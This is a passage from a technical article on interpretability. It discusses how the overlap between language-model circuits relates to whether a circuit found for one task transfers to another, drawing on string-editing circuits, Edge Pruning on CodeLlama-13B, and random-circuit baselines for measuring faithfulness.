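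This was an early result from one small model, but later work suggests that one-way transfer is common. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, most pairs of task variants transferred in only one direction, although they overlapped about as much as the pairs that transferred in both. Overlap and transfer can still lead to the same conclusion about broad groups of tasks. Kisako and colleagues measured both in five models and concluded that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate.

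### Circuits that edit strings

Mondorf and colleagues studied much more closely related tasks. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. For each operation, they then learned a mask that kept the neurons the operation needed and replaced the others with their average activations. Among the operations on a single string, echo duplicates the last symbol, repeat writes the string twice, swap exchanges the first and last symbols, and shift moves the first symbol to the end. Among those that take two strings, prepend puts the second string before the first, and remove-second returns only the first.

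Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more with each other, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42 and overlap coefficients near 0.60. Each of these three circuits contains about 16% of the neurons, so the uniform null gives an IoU of about 0.09. Yet they transferred to each other's operations worse than several pairs with less overlap did. The table gives the share of outputs that were entirely correct when each circuit was used for the other operation.

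| Circuits | IoU | Overlap coefficient | Overlap coefficient by chance | Accuracy on the other operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse and swap | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.16 | reverse circuit 1%, swap circuit 27% |
| Swap and shift | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.16 | swap circuit 7%, shift circuit 0% |
| Reverse and shift | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.16 | both 0% |
| Echo and copy | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.15 | echo circuit 83%, copy circuit 0% |
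| Repeat and copy | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.20 | repeat circuit 90%, copy circuit 0% |
| Prepend and remove-second | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.39 | prepend circuit 88%, remove-second circuit 0% |

Correcting for chance makes the mismatch larger. The prepend circuit is the largest of the ten, with 39% of the neurons, so it would contain about 39% of a random circuit. It contains 46% of the remove-second circuit, only slightly more, but performs that operation with 88% accuracy. The chance values are approximate because the published overlaps don't quite match the published circuit sizes. A null model that preserved the number of neurons in each module would probably give higher chance values, since all the circuits for single-string operations keep few neurons in the decoder's self-attention and feed-forward modules.

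Random variation in mask training is unlikely to explain these results, because five prepend circuits trained with different random seeds were identical.

A circuit can appear to transfer partly because the two operations sometimes give the same answer. Reverse and swap give the same output for any string of up to three symbols, so short strings may account for part of the swap circuit's 27%. Mondorf and colleagues also compared each circuit's output probabilities with those of the full model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over all positions, but 0.01 at the positions where copy and swap require different symbols.

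A circuit can fail at a task even if it contains another circuit that performs the task well. Mondorf and colleagues combined the repeat and reverse circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either. The combined circuit has an overlap coefficient of 1 with the reverse circuit, but its accuracy on reversing was 10%, compared with 96% for the reverse circuit alone. Its accuracy on echo was 78%, compared with 6% for the repeat circuit and 0% for the reverse circuit.

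The ablation values may explain part of these failures. When Mondorf and colleagues tested a circuit on another operation, they still ablated neurons to the averages from the circuit's original operation, and for the combined circuit they used the averages from repeat. When the reverse circuit ran on swap, the ablated neurons carried activations typical of reversing, which could have disrupted the output even if the circuit contained every neuron needed for swap. Kisako and colleagues avoid this by taking both the clean and the corrupted activations from the target task, so that only the choice of edges transfers.

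### Two ways of prompting CodeLlama-13B

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) tested the shared part of two circuits on its own. Edge Pruning gives each edge a trainable number between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations. It trains these numbers to match the full model's output while pushing most of them towards 0, then rounds them to decide which edges to keep.

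They applied it to CodeLlama-13B on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One prompt gave instructions and the other gave three worked examples. Each circuit contained at most 0.04% of the model's edges.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
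| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit and 44.6% of the larger one, for an IoU of 0.35. Under the uniform null the expected number is

$$E[S] = \frac{1{,}041 \times 1{,}464}{3{,}872{,}820} = 0.39$$

so about two thirds of random pairs would share no edge at all. The observed overlap is about 1,660 times the expected one (the paper gives a ratio of over 1,700). The maximum ratio for these sizes is about 2,650.

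The accuracy of the shared edges is better evidence of a common mechanism than the ratio is, because it shows that these edges alone retain much of the circuit's accuracy. But dropping the other 811 edges from the circuit found with examples still lowers its accuracy on that prompt by 19 percentage points. The two prompts also pose the same kind of problem, so this is an easier case for transfer than two different tasks.

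The expected accuracy of a circuit with no relevant edges is harder to determine. An empty circuit reproduces the model's response to the corrupted prompt, which in this method should have a different answer, so its accuracy could be well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between true and false. Running random circuits of 653 edges would provide a measured baseline.

The study also has no upper reference point for overlap in CodeLlama-13B, because it found only one circuit for each kind of prompt. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. In GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated circuit discovery with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks, and pairs of circuits for the same task had edge IoUs of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. An IoU of 0.35 between the two kinds of prompt may therefore be close to what repeated discovery would produce for a single kind of prompt, though the models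 and tasks differ.

### Why heavy overlap can fail and light overlap can succeed

Overlap measures count every shared component equally, but a task may depend on a few of them. In the 400-head example, circuit A contains 10 of the 20 heads in circuit B. Suppose task B requires five particular heads from its circuit, and A's 10 are a random half of the 20. The probability that A has all five is

$$\frac{\binom{15}{5}}{\binom{20}{10}} = \frac{3{,}003}{184{,}756} = 0.016$$

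With the same overlap, the probability that A can perform task B is 0.984 if any one of the five heads is enough because they all do the same job. Even if A contained 18 of B's 20 heads, it would contain all five only 55% of the time.

Real circuits can overlap heavily with a reference circuit and still be unfaithful. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuit that edge attribution patching (EAP) found at around 250 edges overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but its faithfulness was poor. Hanna and colleagues think this is probably because EAP missed a crucial edge into the first MLP block. They also found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-made IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had 51%.

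A circuit can transfer successfully despite low overlap when the model has several routes to the same answer. If either of two edges is sufficient, a pruning method may keep only one, and small differences between prompts can determine which. Makou and colleagues explain the differences between their word-copying circuits this way. In the four larger models, the edges common to most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The remaining edges lowered the IoU but contributed little to performance. The deliberately dissimilar circuits of Chen and colleagues are a more extreme case.

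Weighting overlap by each edge's importance might predict transfer better, and Hanna and colleagues encourage researchers to publish edge scores for such comparisons. But scores obtained by changing one edge at a time can miss redundancy, because removing one of two interchangeable edges has little effect while the other remains.

### Random circuits as a baseline for transfer

Tests of transfer need their own chance baseline because larger circuits can succeed on another task for reasons unrelated to a shared mechanism. The full model, treated as a circuit, transfers perfectly to every task. Hanna and colleagues suggest that size partly explains why the hypernymy circuit was moderately faithful even on subject–verb agreement and pronoun choice. Size may also have helped the prepend circuit and the combined string-edit circuits. None of the three studies reports how well random circuits of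 the same size perform on the target task.

To obtain this baseline, a researcher can generate many random circuits the size of A's, run each on task B, and average their faithfulness. Random circuits built from whole paths make a stricter comparison than uniform draws of edges, as do circuits for unrelated tasks cut to the same size. If F_AB is the faithfulness of A's circuit on task B, F_BB that of B's own circuit, and F_R the random average, the corrected transfer is

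$$\frac{F_{AB}-F_R}{F_{BB}-F_R}$$

The hypernymy circuit's score of 0.61 on the capital task is already relative to the capital task's own circuit, so F_BB is 1. The corrected value would be 0.59 if random circuits of the same size averaged 0.05, and 0.44 if they averaged 0.30.

Small denominators can exaggerate transfer. Kisako and colleagues warn that dividing by the faithfulness of the target's own circuit inflates the result when that circuit works poorly. For example, a transferred circuit's faithfulness of 0.30 becomes 0.75 if the target's own circuit reaches 0.40. The same problem arises when the full model performs similarly on clean and corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small, an increase of 0.1 in the probability difference raises faithfulness by 31 percentage points on subject–verb agreement, but by 6 on Greater-Than with number sequences. Reporting the unscaled metric alongside the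 ratio helps readers spot these cases.

The random circuits also need the same ablation procedure as the real ones. Some studies select edges but leave every outgoing edge of each selected node intact when they test the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Two circuits with the same nodes but different edges could then appear to transfer because of connections that are in neither circuit.
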